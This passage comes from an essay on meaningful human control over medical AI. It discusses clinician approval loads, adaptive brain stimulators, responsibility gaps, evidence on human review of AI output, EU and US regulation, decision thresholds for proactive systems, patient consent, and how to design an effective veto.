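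Tracing can also fail, even though the doctor's name is on every order. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe programmers who know a weapon's limits but leave responsibility for its use to the commanders, who accept it but overestimate the weapon. A hospital could easily have the same problem. The developers might know that the tool ignores nurses' notes but assume that the doctor reads them, while the doctor knows that she answers for her orders but assumes that the tool has taken the notes into account. Tracing fails here because it requires one person who understands both the tool's limits and their own responsibility for its use.

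The hospital might gain control by asking for fewer approvals. Suppose that 180 of the 200 orders are routine repeats. A senior pharmacist could write the rules under which these go ahead, learn where the tool fails and accept responsibility for the results. The doctor could then spend her ten minutes on the other 20 orders, at 30 seconds each. The pharmacist would understand how the routine orders came about, even though nobody approved them one by one. This would be an improvement only if the pharmacist had the time and authority to change the rules when they went wrong, and if the tool could reliably tell a routine order from an unusual one, even in cases like the old man's, where the blood test looked routine.

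### An implant that nobody watches

An adaptive brain stimulator makes changes without anyone approving each one, so whether people control it depends on what they do before switching it on and at follow-up appointments.

Suppose a clinician has checked that the beta activity of a man with Parkinson's disease rises when his movement gets worse. She has set limits on the current and knows that electrical artefacts can distort the device's readings. She has also shown him how to switch to conventional stimulation and told him whom to call. When his symptoms change, the device responds within the limits she chose for his benefit. If it harms him, the decision can be traced to her, and possibly to the manufacturer. He may not feel that he controls any of this, but the experiments on agency showed that such feelings are poor evidence of control. His device can meet both conditions for meaningful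 human control without a human in the loop.

Some writers on autonomous weapons similarly argue that commanders who follow a proper targeting procedure keep control even if no operator is involved at the moment of attack. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree that control does not require closeness in time or space, but they doubt that existing procedures are enough, because a commander has to understand so much about the weapon. The same doubt applies in clinics, because a clinician who has completed the manufacturer's checklist may still not know how the stimulator will behave when her patient is asleep.

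Control over an implant can also lapse without any change in the device. If the clinician leaves and nobody takes over her patients, the stimulator will keep working as before, but there may be no one left who both understands its settings and feels responsible for them.

Tracking is harder when the device treats a mood. One of the researchers Muñoz and colleagues interviewed imagined a stimulator that classified a patient's happiness at a wedding as hypomania. Like the program that looked for snow, it would be responding to a sign that often accompanies the relevant fact but did not in this case. Designers can sometimes limit the damage without making the device more accurate. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give the example of separate lanes that keep automated cars away from cyclists they cannot handle safely. Narrow limits on a stimulator's current are a similar precaution.

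### What medicine has made of the idea

*Epistemic Justice as a Condition for Meaningful Human Control Over Medical AI* (Pozzi and Santoni de Sio, 2026) describes an early account of meaningful human control in medicine, by Braun and colleagues. The account calls for a legally accountable human, for patients to have a say in how others use their data, and for clinicians to have the authority to decide when to follow an AI's recommendation. Pozzi and Santoni de Sio consider it too general to help determine whether a clinician controls a particular system.

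Hille, Hummel and Braun (2023), in *Meaningful Human Control over AI for Health?*, searched the literature up to September 2021 and found 42 works on health that used the term "meaningful human control". Twenty-eight of them devoted only one or two paragraphs to it. The researchers analysed 168 passages, and 124 did not say what such control was for. The rest mostly mentioned compliance with ethical or legal norms, or attributing responsibility. Clinicians appeared as the people in control 25 times and patients only five times. Hille and colleagues conclude that health does not yet have a robust concept of meaningful human control. Their search ended before language models came into wide use, so it cannot show whether the literature has improved since.

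They propose distinguishing between enabling, exercising and evaluating control. In the example of the 200 orders, the developers would enable control by making the tool show the nurse's note, the doctor would exercise it by cancelling the blood test, and somebody would have to evaluate whether doctors cancel such tests when they should. A hospital that only asks whether its doctors can override the tool therefore does not check whether the tool shows them the information they need, or whether they override it when they should. But the distinction does not establish how much control is enough, so Pozzi and Santoni de Sio return to tracking and tracing.

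They add that patients are among the people whose reasons a medical system must track, and that a system cannot respond to reasons it never receives. They discuss an AI system that helps clinicians manage pain. If staff do not believe a patient's account of her pain, or the record has no place for it, the system may not use it, however accurate its calculations are. A better algorithm would not solve this problem, which begins with whom the staff believe and what they write down.

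The American Medical Informatics Association (AMIA), a professional body for specialists in health information, is more practical. AMIA's *Proposed Policy Positions* argue that a clinician's check of the output is not enough, because clinicians train for years in medicine but not in computing, and have little information about a system when they use it. AMIA therefore distinguishes four "loops" in which people oversee decision support:

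| Loop | What people do in it | In the example of the 200 orders |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Clinicians and patients help to develop the tool | Nurses point out that patients' wishes are in their notes |
| Clinical | Clinicians accept, modify or override the output | The doctor cancels the blood test |
| Governance | An institution decides what to deploy and on what evidence | A committee decides which orders the tool may queue |
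| Learning | Someone monitors performance and answers for updates | A named person counts unwanted tests after each update |

The proposals are not fully consistent. AMIA says that decision support is generally seen as lower risk if a clinician stands between the software and the patient. That is reasonable if she checks the output, but AMIA itself argues that she often cannot. A tool that requires 200 approvals a day is therefore riskier than this classification implies. AMIA also wants humans, and not just a second AI, to review a system's explanations and documentation. This would be an argument against a hospital relying entirely on a signal such as Qazi and colleagues' traffic light, which other language models generated.

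### Who answers for a mistake

In *When Doctors and AI Interact*, Verdicchio and Perin (2022) consider a doctor who uses an AI system to read a scan. The system misses cancerous tissue and, relying on its output, she tells the patient there is no cancer. If the developers could not have foreseen this particular mistake, the doctor had no way to detect it, and the hospital had bought an approved product, it may seem that nobody is responsible.

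In 2004, the philosopher Andreas Matthias described what is now known as the responsibility gap, in which an AI's decision wrongs someone but no human meets the conditions for being responsible. Pozzi and Santoni de Sio stress that the problem is not only about blame. A doctor who does not understand a recommendation cannot justify it to a patient who asks, and may find it harder to live up to the standards of her profession.

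Blame can also fall on the wrong person. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argued that blame tends to fall on the human closest to an accident, even if that person had little control over what the machine did. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In Elish's comparison, the human operator absorbs the blame and protects the technology. The doctor with the 200 orders could easily end up taking the blame in this way, because her name is on the order for the blood test, while the developers' decision to ignore nurses' notes is not in the patient's record. If the hospital only reprimands her, the tool will keep queuing unwanted tests.

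Experiments with laypeople suggest how juries might judge doctors. In 2021 Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer had about 2,000 American adults judge a doctor who had received AI advice and whose patient came to harm. If the AI had recommended standard treatment, participants judged the doctor more favourably when she had followed the advice. If it had recommended an unusual treatment, she gained no similar protection by rejecting it and giving standard treatment. In a 2025 experiment by Bernstein and colleagues, participants judged a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed or lung cancer. They were more likely to side with the patient if an AI had flagged the abnormality than if the AI had also missed it.

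In a real trial, jurors hear experts and discuss the case, so their verdicts could differ. But a radiologist who expects to be judged this way has a reason to follow every flag, even those she believes are wrong, because over-relying on the system will make her safer in court. Her patients may then have scans and biopsies they do not need.

Verdicchio and Perin reject the idea of closing the gap by holding the AI responsible. They argue that a responsible agent must be able to make decisions and be aware of them as her own, and that an AI system lacks this awareness. People can switch it off, reprogram it or ban it, but only to prevent further harm, and the duties remain with the humans who design, sell and use it. They also do not think that responsibility simply passes from the doctor to the developer as a system becomes more automated, because too many other people are involved. For example,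 they describe a program that looks for malformations in one part of the brain. Its results depend on the doctors who classified earlier scans, on the software that cleans up the images and on the "average brain" to which the program scales each patient's scan.

They propose using the principle of confidence to decide when the doctor is at fault. Under this principle, people who work together may assume that the others are doing their jobs properly unless there are clear signs otherwise, so a surgeon does not have to watch the anaesthetist all the time. The doctor who relied on the scan would therefore be at fault only if, for example, she had used the system for an unauthorised purpose or had concrete reasons to doubt it.

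This would protect doctors from some misplaced blame, but Verdicchio and Perin concede that it assumes a reliable system. They also concede that a doctor may have to check a result to notice that something is wrong with it, which is the effort the principle was meant to spare her. A system may also be reliable for one kind of output and not for another. In their 2026 test of the second version of Epic's sepsis model, Wong and colleagues set the thresholds so that it flagged 60% of the patients who developed sepsis and missed the other 40%. At such thresholds, it would be a mistake to let doctors treat the absence of an alert like a competent colleague's assurance that a patient is not developing sepsis. If the hospital knows the miss rate and does not tell its staff, the hospital should bear most of the blame when they miss a case.

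Networks of AI agents will make it harder to find the person responsible. Ranisch and Salloch point out that one agent's output can become the next agent's input, so that errors compound. If five agents work in sequence, each is right 95% of the time, and none corrects the others' mistakes, then

share of correct results = 0.95⁵ ≈ 77%.

A doctor who sees only the final recommendation cannot tell which agent went wrong. Five teams may each understand their own agent, but tracing also requires someone who understands what the five agents do together.

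### When human review makes decisions worse

If an AI is more accurate than the doctors who review its output, their review may harm patients. *Physician's autonomy in the face of AI support* (2024) supplies the ethical premise for this objection to review. It argues that patients have a right to make unwise decisions about their own lives, but that doctors have discretion only because it helps them serve patients, so they have no right to it where something else serves patients better.

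Doctors who reject too many correct answers from an accurate AI do worse than the AI alone. A hospital that insists on their review then accepts extra wrong diagnoses to keep a human in charge, which would be hard to justify to the misdiagnosed patients.

The broadest evidence comes from a meta-analysis of 106 experiments in medicine and other fields (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024). On average, people working with an AI did better than people alone, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone. These losses occurred mainly in decision-making tasks. The combination tended to do better than either alone when people were better than the AI, but adding a person tended to make the results worse when the AI was better. The experiments appeared between 2020 and mid-2023, so the averages are weak evidence about current language models.

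Newer trials have not settled the matter. In the 2024 trial by Goh and colleagues, GPT-4 alone did much better than the physicians who could use it. In the same group's 2025 trial, on decisions about treatment and further tests, physicians with GPT-4 scored about as high as GPT-4 alone, so their involvement made little difference to the result. Both trials used written cases, in which someone had already questioned and examined the patient and picked out what was important. A system that does well on such a summary could do much worse with a confused patient who forgets to mention his new tablets. But GPT-4 is now an old model, and the objection becomes stronger as models improve.

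The MASAI trial of breast screening, which involved real patients, supports a more moderate version of the objection. AI-supported screening found more cancers even though radiologists did less reading. But at least one radiologist still read each mammogram, so the trial is evidence for reducing human review, not for abandoning it.

Defenders of human review can reply that average accuracy doesn't show rare disasters. Suppose an AI alone makes 20 mistakes in 1,000 cases, including a fatal overdose, while the AI with review makes 30, all minor. Review then lowers accuracy by one percentage point but saves a life. However, the reviewer has to notice the overdose, and a doctor who has approved thousands of correct doses may not, especially if she has lost the habit of calculating doses herself. For a known danger such as an overdose, a fixed limit in the software is more reliable than a tired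 doctor. Human review is more valuable for dangers that nobody anticipated.

Review is also weak when the doctor and the AI make the same mistake. *Beyond Algorithmic Oversight* (Omeljančiuk, Peičius and colleagues, 2026) cites research on "false confirmation", in which an AI agrees with a clinician's wrong first assessment and the clinician accepts that agreement uncritically. In that research, such errors occurred in 5% to 30% of clinical decisions, depending on how accurate the clinician and the system were, and explanations from the AI did little to reduce them.

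Omeljančiuk and colleagues defend human judgement on different grounds. They argue that an accurate prediction is not the same as the right decision. An AI may correctly predict that an operation would give a woman of 85 two more years, but she may prefer to avoid it and spend her remaining time at home. They therefore give clinical judgement priority over an AI's output and would prohibit "forced automation", although they accept that a doctor fails in her duty if she refuses, without good reason, a tool proven to reduce errors. Their argument is a good reason for a doctor to discuss the operation with the patient, but a poor reason for a doctor to re-read every ECG, because the patient's values don't affect whether her heartbeat is irregular. It also doesn't support approvals that a doctor gives in three seconds, because that leaves her no time to consider the patient's values.

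Another reply is that patients need someone who can answer for a decision, but a person can do this without having approved the decision individually. If the head of a cardiology department has tested an ECG program, knows which patients it fails for, and decides to use it without routine review, she can explain this choice to a patient it harmed. The accuracy objection therefore counts against the rule that a doctor must approve every output, but not against meaningful human control, which people can exercise by choosing, testing and monitoring a system.

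Verdicchio and Perin accept that some systems may already be as accurate as doctors, but reject full automation because of the risk of attack and because patients have a right to an explanation. An attacker can reverse an AI's reading of an image by changing a few pixels, which a human would not notice. This is a good reason for a doctor to look at some of the images herself, since the change would not fool her, but approving the AI's reading without looking at the image gives no protection. The argument from explanation is too broad. Verdicchio and Perin conclude that a doctor must take an active part in every decision. Taken literally, this would rule out automated insulin pumps, which adjust doses without a doctor and which most users welcome.

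*Physician's autonomy in the face of AI support* names three conditions for doctors' judgement to count when they review an AI's output: enough information about the system, the skill to combine its output with other evidence, and the freedom to depart from it when they have good reasons. The essay holds that doctors need this discretion for now because AI tools have serious limitations. A hospital that does not provide these conditions should not treat its doctors as a safeguard.

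### What the law asks for

The European Union's AI Act classes many medical AI systems as high-risk, and Article 14 requires developers to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Verdicchio and Perin discuss the 2021 draft, and the final 2024 version keeps the draft's main requirements. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to remain aware of the tendency to over-rely on it, which Article 14 calls automation bias.

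The law is unusual in naming a psychological bias, but making people aware of the bias is a weak remedy, since planted errors misled the physicians in the Pakistani trial despite their training. Article 26 may do more for the doctor with the 200 orders, because it requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. However, the National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amending law had postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system.

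The EU's data protection law gives people a right not to be subject to decisions that significantly affect them and are based solely on automated processing. Verdicchio and Perin note that lawyers disagree about whether this prohibits opaque systems. On one reading, it prohibits medical decisions made without significant human intervention, and three seconds per order would hardly count.

In the United States, the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some decision-support software for health professionals from FDA regulation as a medical device. To qualify, the software must not analyse medical images or signals, and it must let the professional independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that she does not rely primarily on the software. The FDA, which revised its guidance on these rules in January 2026, does not regard software for time-critical decisions as exempt, because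 the professional is unlikely to have time for this review. Adaptive brain stimulators are not exempt either, so manufacturers need the FDA's approval before they can sell them.

The exemption requires the software to make independent review possible, but doesn't require the review to take place. A tool that shows its reasons and sources next to each of the 200 orders might qualify, even though a doctor with three seconds per order will read almost none of them. AMIA wants federal law to require safeguards beyond clinicians' own judgement, and warns that differing state rules would lead to different decisions in comparable situations. Utah's waiver for prescription renewals shows how far a single state can depart from the usual requirements. Neither Article 14 nor the FDA's guidance limits how many approvals a hospital may demand from one doctor in a day.

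## When a medical system may act before it is asked

People can control a medical system without approving everything it does, so they have to decide which steps it may take unasked. The case for letting it act first usually has four premises:

1. Waiting for someone to decide would do harm.
2. The system's prediction is good enough.
3. The patient has agreed to such acts, or would agree.
4. Someone can undo the act if it turns out to be wrong.

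An insulin pump that lowers the dose at night when it forecasts low glucose meets all four conditions. The patient is asleep and in danger, the forecast uses readings from the last few minutes, she chose the pump, and the pump can raise the dose again. In this section, "the user" means a patient, except where we discuss a hospital's alerts and orders.

Few cases are as clear. Asking first does harm only if it takes too long. A sepsis alert that comes hours ahead leaves time to ask, but an adaptive stimulator that responds within a single step does not. The fourth premise isn't always necessary. An implanted defibrillator's shock can't be undone, but without it the patient might die within minutes.

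### How sure the system has to be

The best-known rule for when a system may act before it is asked comes from office software. *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) describes LookOut, a program that read a person's email and estimated the probability that she wanted to schedule a meeting. If the probability was low, LookOut did nothing. If it was higher, LookOut asked her, and if it was higher still, LookOut opened her calendar and filled in the appointment.

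The program can act or not, and the person may or may not want it to, so there are four possible outcomes. Horvitz gives each a value and has the program choose the option with the best expected value. To simplify, suppose that acting when there is a need and waiting when there is none cost nothing. A needless act costs 1 and a missed one costs 9. If p is the probability of need, then

expected cost of acting = (1 − p) × 1

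expected cost of waiting = p × 9.

If p is the probability that an act is needed, acting is better when 1 − p is less than 9p, because a missed need is nine times as bad as a needless act. The system should therefore act when p exceeds 1 ÷ (1 + 9) = 0.10, even though almost nine in ten of its acts will be needless just above this threshold.

Doctors used this rule before software designers did. *Should Malaria Treatment Be Guided by a Point of Care Rapid Test?* traces it to a 1975 paper by Pauker and Kassirer, and *Dual Processing Model for Medical Decision-Making* gives the threshold probability for treatment as 1 ÷ (1 + benefit ÷ harm). *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine* explains why thresholds differ so much. A doctor may treat malaria when it is not very likely, because it can kill quickly, but will want to be nearly certain of the diagnosis before starting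 chemotherapy.

The calculation so far leaves out the loss of control. *Knowing Isn't Understanding* (2026) describes research in Horvitz's tradition as balancing efficiency against disruption and loss of control. Horvitz's own examples are mostly about disruption, such as an appointment window that covers what the person is reading. But a patient can also mind that a device acted without asking her, even when it was right about what she needed. Suppose every uninvited act adds 1 to the expected harm. The expected harm of acting now is then (1 − p) + 1 = 2 − p, which is lower than that of waiting only when p exceeds 0.20.

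The choice of threshold can change the decision. In the earlier example of a hospital with 1,000 patients, about 14% of the alerts were correct, so starting treatment on every alert would be justified at a threshold of 0.10 but not at 0.20.

The system may also be able to ask first. Suppose that the user answers at once and correctly, and that an act she has agreed to doesn't cost her any control. The best choice then depends on the cost of asking:

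| Cost of asking | Wait if p is | Ask if p is | Act if p is |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | below 0.06 | above 0.06 | never |
| 1.5 | below 0.17 | 0.17 to 0.50 | above 0.50 |
| 5 | below 0.20 | never | above 0.20 |

Acting carries a loss of at least 1 even when the need is certain, so asking is always better if its loss is 0.5. If time is short and asking carries a loss of 5, asking is never worthwhile, because the loss from acting is at most 2. The middle row shows the case Horvitz considers typical, in which the system asks once the probability of need passes one threshold and acts once it passes a higher one.

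Users don't always answer. If a user misses one question in five and the system then does nothing, the low-burden question has an expected loss of 0.5 + 0.2 × 9p, and acting becomes better once p exceeds about 0.54. There may therefore be good reason for a device that asks at night to act without an answer, although asking earlier in the day might be a simpler solution.

The calculation also treats waiting as final, but a system that stays silent can keep observing and act later, as Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Proactive Service Agents*, a survey of AI agents that take the initiative. If waiting five minutes for more glucose readings would show whether to act and do little harm, a pump should wait even when p is above the threshold. A single threshold can also fail because probabilities and values are not always independent, as *The threshold model revisited* notes. For example,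 the patients most likely to have sepsis may also be the ones for whom missing it would be worst.

### Who sets the costs

The harm ratings of 1, 9, 0.5 and 5 are only illustrations, and choosing real ones is partly an ethical question. If a patient rates the harm of a missed act at 4 instead of 9, the threshold rises from 0.20 to 0.40. A hospital that fears lawsuits over missed cases might rate the harm of a miss very high and the harm of lost control at zero, since the patient bears that harm.

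LookOut let users set the values or the thresholds themselves. Patients could set some of these too, but many can't judge how dangerous a missed dose is. It would be sensible for clinicians to estimate the medical harms and for patients to say how much they mind the system acting without being asked.

Some limits should hold however large the benefit of crossing them. If a system simply weighs a patient's loss of control against the benefit of acting, a large enough benefit will always win, even when the patient has refused the treatment. Tang and colleagues therefore treat permission as a hard limit. The system may choose only among acts the person has permitted, and when permission is unclear, it may ask but not act. In medicine this needs an exception for emergencies, because doctors treat unconscious patients who have left no instructions. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) notes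 that authority and consent were not the main concern of research in Horvitz's tradition, so Horvitz's rule is best used within the limits of what a patient has permitted.

### What patients say they would allow

In *How Much Decision Power Should (A)I Have?*, Kim, Vegt and colleagues (2024) asked 27 women with recent experience of pregnancy to imagine themselves in an interactive story. They interviewed 12 and surveyed the other 15 online. In the story, an AI system used continuous monitoring to predict the risk of pre-eclampsia, a dangerous pregnancy condition involving high blood pressure.

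The women made two decisions. The first was how much calcium to take to lower the risk of pre-eclampsia, which could endanger both mother and child. The second, in the 30th week, was when to deliver the baby if pre-eclampsia developed. They could decide without AI, use a calculator to test their own plans, get recommendations from a virtual adviser, or let a "virtual doctor" decide for them.

| Choice | Calcium | Delivery date |
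|---|---|---|
| No AI | 3 | 5 |
| Calculator | 11 | 4 |
| Virtual adviser | 9 | 16 |
| Virtual doctor | 4 | 2 |

Few women chose the virtual doctor, although it needed their approval to start and they could stop it. Ten women gave the AI a larger role in the higher-stakes delivery decision than in the calcium decision, and eight gave it a smaller one. One woman liked the calculator for calcium but feared that, with so many possible delivery dates, she would miss the right one. Another, who had had diabetes in pregnancy, chose the virtual doctor for calcium so that she would have one less thing to worry about. Nobody wanted to use AI for the delivery decision without a health professional.

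The study was small, and the story ended well whatever the women chose. The evidence that they moved from the calculator to the adviser when the stakes rose is also weaker than reported. The paper gives a p-value of 0.0022, but its test statistic corresponds to about 0.022, and the test treats the two decisions as if different women had made them.

Other surveys also find that patients view AI more favorably when it doesn't act alone. In *Multinational Attitudes Toward AI in Health Care and Diagnostics Among Hospital Patients*, a survey of 13,806 patients in 43 countries, 57.6% had a generally positive view of AI in healthcare. In *Current patient attitudes to artificial intelligence applications in radiology*, support for AI's usefulness and safety averaged 3.4 on a scale from 1 to 5, but support for autonomous use averaged 1.9. *Patient Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence in Cancer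 Care* reviewed nine studies of patients' preferences and found that most patients wanted doctors to use AI as a tool, though some would trust AI alone if it was more accurate. Participants in *Cautious optimism* wanted to be able to opt out at any time. One participant accepted that systems might run independently when the stakes were low, as long as people could still intervene.

People who live with automated devices are more welcoming of automation. Most of the adolescents with fully automated insulin pumps, for example, were happy to let the system control their glucose. They may already have been keener on technology, but a pump also does work they would otherwise do themselves, whereas AI in radiology might replace a doctor the patient trusts.

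Control by doctors differs from control by patients. In *Receptiveness of physicians towards artificial intelligence-driven drug prescription*, 65.8% of physicians valued their own autonomy more than an AI model's clinical efficacy. In *Investigating Patient Trust and Intention to Act in AI-Supported Clinical Decisions*, patients raised concerns about their autonomy and about care that ignored their needs more often when they commented on doctors than when they commented on AI. Requiring a doctor to approve every action the system takes may therefore do little for patients who feel their doctor doesn't listen.

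### Agreeing once to many acts

Richter (2026), in *The foundational role of autonomy for brain-computer interfaces*, considers an implant that would treat epileptic seizures without asking the patient each time. The patient would give standing consent at the start. Following earlier work by Gilbert, Richter insists that the patient must be able to switch the device off at any time.

Richter discusses the fictional case of Cora, who has a stimulator that treats her depression automatically. She can foresee what kind of treatment the device will give and within what limits, but not every situation in which it will act. At a funeral, for example, it might detect her sadness and relieve it. Cora agreed to treatment for depression, but she probably didn't mean to give up grief. A more accurate sensor might not help because, as Richter notes, even psychiatrists disagree about where grief ends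 and depression begins.

Patients may also not foresee losing the device. Van Stuijvenberg and colleagues report that one developer described a paralysed participant who had to stop using a brain-controlled exoskeleton when the trial ended. Consent to an implant should therefore cover what it will do, who will maintain it and for how long.

Consent can become outdated as software changes. Tang and colleagues propose a scheme for AI agents in which a record lists which acts a person has permitted, for what purpose and until when. Only the person's explicit decision can change the record, so continuing to accept the agent's help does not count as new permission. By this standard, a patient does not consent to an update by leaving her stimulator on afterwards.

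Asking a patient to consent again after every minor fix would soon teach her to agree without reading. It is better to ask again only when a change could reasonably have affected her original decision. She would need to consent to an update that made her tremor device respond to her mood, for example, but not to one that saved battery power.

Her illness and her wishes can change too. One woman in Kim and colleagues' study said she would stop trusting the AI after one piece of advice that didn't work out, and the researchers conclude that asking about preferences once may not be enough. Clinicians could review consent at follow-up appointments. *What Are Humans Doing in the Loop?* argues that patients should help interpret the output of decision support and not be "mere consenters". This would suit implants too. Cora could look through the device's records with her clinician and explain,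 for example, that the low mood it treated one Tuesday was grief.

### Binding oneself in advance

A patient who gives standing consent decides now what may happen to her later, when she may want something else. Ulysses made a similar decision when he had his sailors tie him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens without steering towards them. But he knew what the danger was and roughly how long it would last, and he ordered his crew to ignore him if he begged for release. A patient who can switch her implant off has bound herself in this way only if she has also agreed that others may ignore her later objections.

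There can be good reasons for such an agreement. Richter describes a 62-year-old Dutch man who became permanently manic after receiving a brain stimulator for Parkinson's disease. Medication could not control the mania, and his doctors thought he could not give informed consent while the stimulator was on. Richter suggests that patients could leave instructions for such a case, but thinks it would be too intrusive to remove an implant because of a personality change alone, even if the patient had asked for this beforehand.

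This distinction makes sense if the later person can still weigh reasons and simply disagrees with her earlier self. Without it, a person's past wishes could overrule every change of mind. It is less convincing as an argument against milder measures. Turning the current down for a day could let the patient compare the two states and decide again, without surgery. Advance instructions could ask for such a trial period, though it would be hard on a patient whose tremor returned.

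### Which decisions a patient can hand over

Richter uses the word "autonomy" for machines as well as people and distinguishes three levels, which he takes from the philosopher Christoph Hubig:

| Level | What it involves | Example | Can a system take it over? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operational | Choosing the means to a given goal | Driver assistance in a car | Almost completely, within limits |
| Strategic | Choosing or ranking goals within a wider aim | A self-driving car that chooses a detour | Partly, if people can intervene |
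| Moral | Recognising a principle as one's own reason for acting | A person who keeps a promise because she thinks she should | No |

Richter mainly argues that patients can hand over the two lower levels without losing the highest. A pacemaker, for example, controls the rhythm of a patient's heart but leaves her as able as before to decide how to live. He considers such delegation acceptable if it preserves or increases the patient's autonomy. At the strategic level, she must also be able to "comprehend, assess, challenge, or interrupt" what the device does.

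This is a useful reminder that not every decision a machine makes is one taken away from its user. Someone who doesn't have to calculate insulin doses has more time for things she cares about. But there are several objections.

The levels are hard to tell apart in practice. Richter places letter-selection software for a paralysed person at the operational level, since it only responds to her input. However, a language model that changes "decide" to "worry" in a patient's sentence about his sister replaces what he wanted to say. The same program can choose the means in one sentence and the goal in the next, so a regulator cannot permanently assign the device to one level.

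A device can also affect decisions at a level that nobody has handed over to it. The Dutch patient hadn't handed over his moral decisions to his stimulator, but the stimulation left him unable to make some of them. Richter's levels describe only which tasks a system takes over, so patients also need to know how the treatment may affect their judgement.

The "or" in Richter's condition leaves it unclear how much understanding and control the patient needs. If an off switch is enough, a device could pursue goals she doesn't understand. If she must also understand, assess and challenge its strategy, few patients could use an adaptive stimulator. Richter wants Cora's device to ask before it stimulates her brain, but concedes that asking several times a day is impractical and that involving her more also gives her more responsibility. A reasonable compromise is for the patient to understand the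 device's goal and limits, while clinicians check how it pursues that goal.

Finally, the requirement that delegation preserve autonomy works only if someone can tell whether it does. Richter calls for studies of patients' experiences to develop suitable measures. Until those measures exist, his principle is more useful for raising questions about a device than for approving it.

### A veto that works

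A veto protects the user only if she notices the act, recognises that it is wrong and has time to stop it. Suppose that a hospital's system starts treatment unless staff object, and that they notice 80% of the wrong treatments, recognise 70% of those as wrong and stop 90% of those in time. Then

share of wrong treatments stopped = 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.9 ≈ 50%.

In the example of the 1,000 patients, about 49 of the 98 people with false alerts would still receive a drug they didn't need. Doubling the time allowed for objections could raise only the last of the three figures, and even raising it to 100% would bring the total to 56%.

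To help people notice what a conversational assistant does unasked, *Proactive AI* (2026) proposes letting users inspect its plans, its reasons and its decisions to stay silent. Users should also be able to cancel planned contact, and the assistant should keep to quiet hours set by an external policy. In a hospital, a list of pending orders with reasons would serve the same purpose if it were short enough to read. An adaptive stimulator works too fast for such a list, so its user needs a record of what the device has done to know when to switch off the automatic mode.

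Staff must also feel free to object. Participants in *Artificial Intelligence in Prehospital Tele-Emergency Medicine*, a survey on emergency care, warned that doctors might avoid disagreeing with AI for fear of legal consequences. A hospital would make this worse if it investigated staff whenever they overruled the AI but never when they accepted its decision.

Stopping an action doesn't always undo its effects. A patient can end stimulation by turning down her stimulator, but stopping an insulin pump doesn't remove the insulin it has already given, and a patient may have to eat sugar to counteract it. Designers can reduce the harm by having the system take a smaller step first. When LookOut couldn't identify the date of a meeting, it showed the whole week and let the person choose. Similarly, *Vision* (2026) suggests that an uncertain assistant might make a suggestion or choose a reversible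 alternative. A hospital system could reserve a scanner for a patient who may need it without ordering the scan, although another patient may then have to wait.

Letting users override a device can be dangerous. Low glucose can cause confusion, for example, so a user may try to override an insulin pump when it is right to withhold insulin. Richter thinks a device should intervene by itself when a decision is urgent and patients have no time to inform themselves, and that patients should be able to override it when they have enough information and understand the consequences. But the device would have to assess whether they understand, and a mistake could leave competent patients unable to stop a treatment they have refused. Richter cites earlier work that found no agreed criteria for when a person or a device may override the other.

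Designers can avoid some of these conflicts by making the veto lead to a safe state. Switching off a brain stimulator can bring back severe symptoms, so the veto could instead switch it from adaptive to conventional stimulation, which ends the automatic adjustments but continues the treatment. The controls can also be asymmetrical, so that a patient whose stimulator acts on the brain's reward system can turn the current down within safe limits but needs a clinician's agreement to turn it up. She could then refuse unwanted stimulation without being able to overuse it.
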